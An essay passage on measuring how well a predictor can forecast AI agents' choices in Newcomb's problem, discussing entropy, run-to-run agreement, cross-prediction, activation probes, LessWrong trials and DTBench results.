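| Entropy over actions | Limits how well anyone can guess a single run without the random draw | Which action is likelier, and whether agents differ |
| Agreement between runs | Shows how often one trial run matches the next | How often two different agents would match |
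| Success forecasts | None, unless the answer key counts one of the choices as correct | The choice itself |
| Cross-prediction | Forecasts the choice directly, if the training data contain similar choices | Separate accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers |
| Probes on the prompt's activations | Can estimate the choice before the agent writes anything, if trained on choices | The random draw |

Entropy can be misleading in both directions. If every agent one-boxes 95 percent of the time, each agent's entropy is only 0.29 bits, but the difference is zero. In Neal's population, where each agent one-boxes with probability 0.8 or 0.2, each agent's entropy is 0.72 bits, but the difference can reach 0.6.

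Agreement becomes useful with one more number. Let *A* be the average agreement between two runs of the same agent, and *B* the agreement between runs of two agents picked at random. A predictor that runs each agent once and copies the result achieves a difference of

a − b = (A − B)/(1 − B).

In Neal's population *A* is 0.68 and *B* is 0.50, so the difference is 0.36, which is also the highest Brier skill anyone could reach without knowing the draw. With more trial runs, a predictor can recognize each agent's usual choice, which raises the difference to 0.6. If all the agents have the same probabilities, *A* equals *B* and trial runs are useless for this purpose, however often they agree.

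Cross-prediction is closest to this task because it predicts behavior instead of correctness. Shapira and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.83 when predicting decisions in a money-dividing game, which would correspond to a difference of about 0.5 under the bell-curve assumption. But some of that score came from recognizing attractive offers. In Newcomb's problem, every agent sees the same boxes, so the predictor has to find differences between the agents.

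A probe trained to detect correct answers would not obviously predict how many boxes the agent will take, so the predictor would need examples labeled with the agent's choices.

### An agent that knows about the predictor

An agent in Newcomb's problem knows that something has predicted its choice, and this knowledge can change what it chooses. Records of the same agent in ordinary negotiations may therefore be a poor guide to that choice. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, adding one line about how similar the other player was switched several models from always defecting to always cooperating.

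The predictor's advertised accuracy can also affect the choices it has to predict. Neal points out that the predictor has to learn how people choose when they believe in a particular accuracy, and then achieve that accuracy. If people are told the predictor is 70 percent accurate, they might choose in a way that allows only 65 percent accuracy, and telling them 65 percent might allow only 60. Neal's solution is to try different figures until one matches the predictor's actual accuracy, which means deceiving the early participants about its record. The search would be much easier with language models, since a researcher can run the same model thousands of times with a different figure in the prompt.

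The forecast also has to stay secret from the agent. If both boxes were transparent, a contrary agent could take only one box when it saw that the second was empty, and both when it saw the million. Neal notes that no forecast about such an agent could be right.

Some agents benefit from being hard to predict. Bell and colleagues discuss *Death in Damascus*, in which a traveler chooses between two cities and Death waits in the one where he predicts the traveler will be. In their version, survival is worth 10, so always going to the same city earns 0 and choosing at random earns 5. An agent that understood both problems would make itself as predictable as possible to the supplier who rewards restraint, and as random as possible to a rival who profits from anticipating its bids. The entropy measured in one setting may therefore not carry over to another.

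### What tests of language models measure

Researchers have put Newcomb's problem to many language models. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, extends an informal trial from June 2025 in which every model chose one box. The new trial used models that were current in early 2026, and its title gives the result. (The rest of the title refers to two other puzzles, about smoking and about probability.)

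These trials measure which answer models give to a well-known question, not how well anyone can predict that answer. When every model one-boxes, always forecasting one-boxing is always right, but the conditional difference is undefined because there are no two-boxers from whom to estimate *b*. The post also cites a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, which found that more capable models were more likely to one-box. In a population that included weaker models, a predictor could use that correlation to get a difference above zero without studying any model's reasoning.

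A person can also play the predictor in a chat and let a language model choose. To measure predictive skill, the person must write down each forecast before the run, hide it from the model, and include agents or prompts that produce both choices. Repeating each case would show whether the person can predict only differences between agents or also differences between runs of one agent.

DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research organization Epoch AI, 407 of the questions test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and don't count toward the score. Random guessing would score 40 percent. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of the capability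 questions correctly.

A score that high shows that a model can reason about accurate predictions of its own behavior and about near-copies of itself. A predictor should therefore expect such a model to understand the game and perhaps to respond to the stated accuracy. The predictor can't tell from the capability score which choice the model would make, since a model can work out what each theory recommends and follow either. The attitude answers are more relevant, and a predictor could use them as inputs, but they concern hypothetical cases, so someone would have to check them against choices with real consequences.

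Comparing two models' answers raises the same base-rate problem. Kundu and colleagues measured the similarity of models partly by how often they gave the same answer to Newcomb-like questions, and noted that two random policies would match about 34 percent of the time. Shared competence raises the agreement rate much further. Two models that each answer 98 percent of capability questions correctly must agree on at least 96 percent of them, even if one always one-boxes and the other always two-boxes. To forecast one model's choice from another's, it is better to count matches on the attitude questions alone and compare them with the matches between models picked at random.
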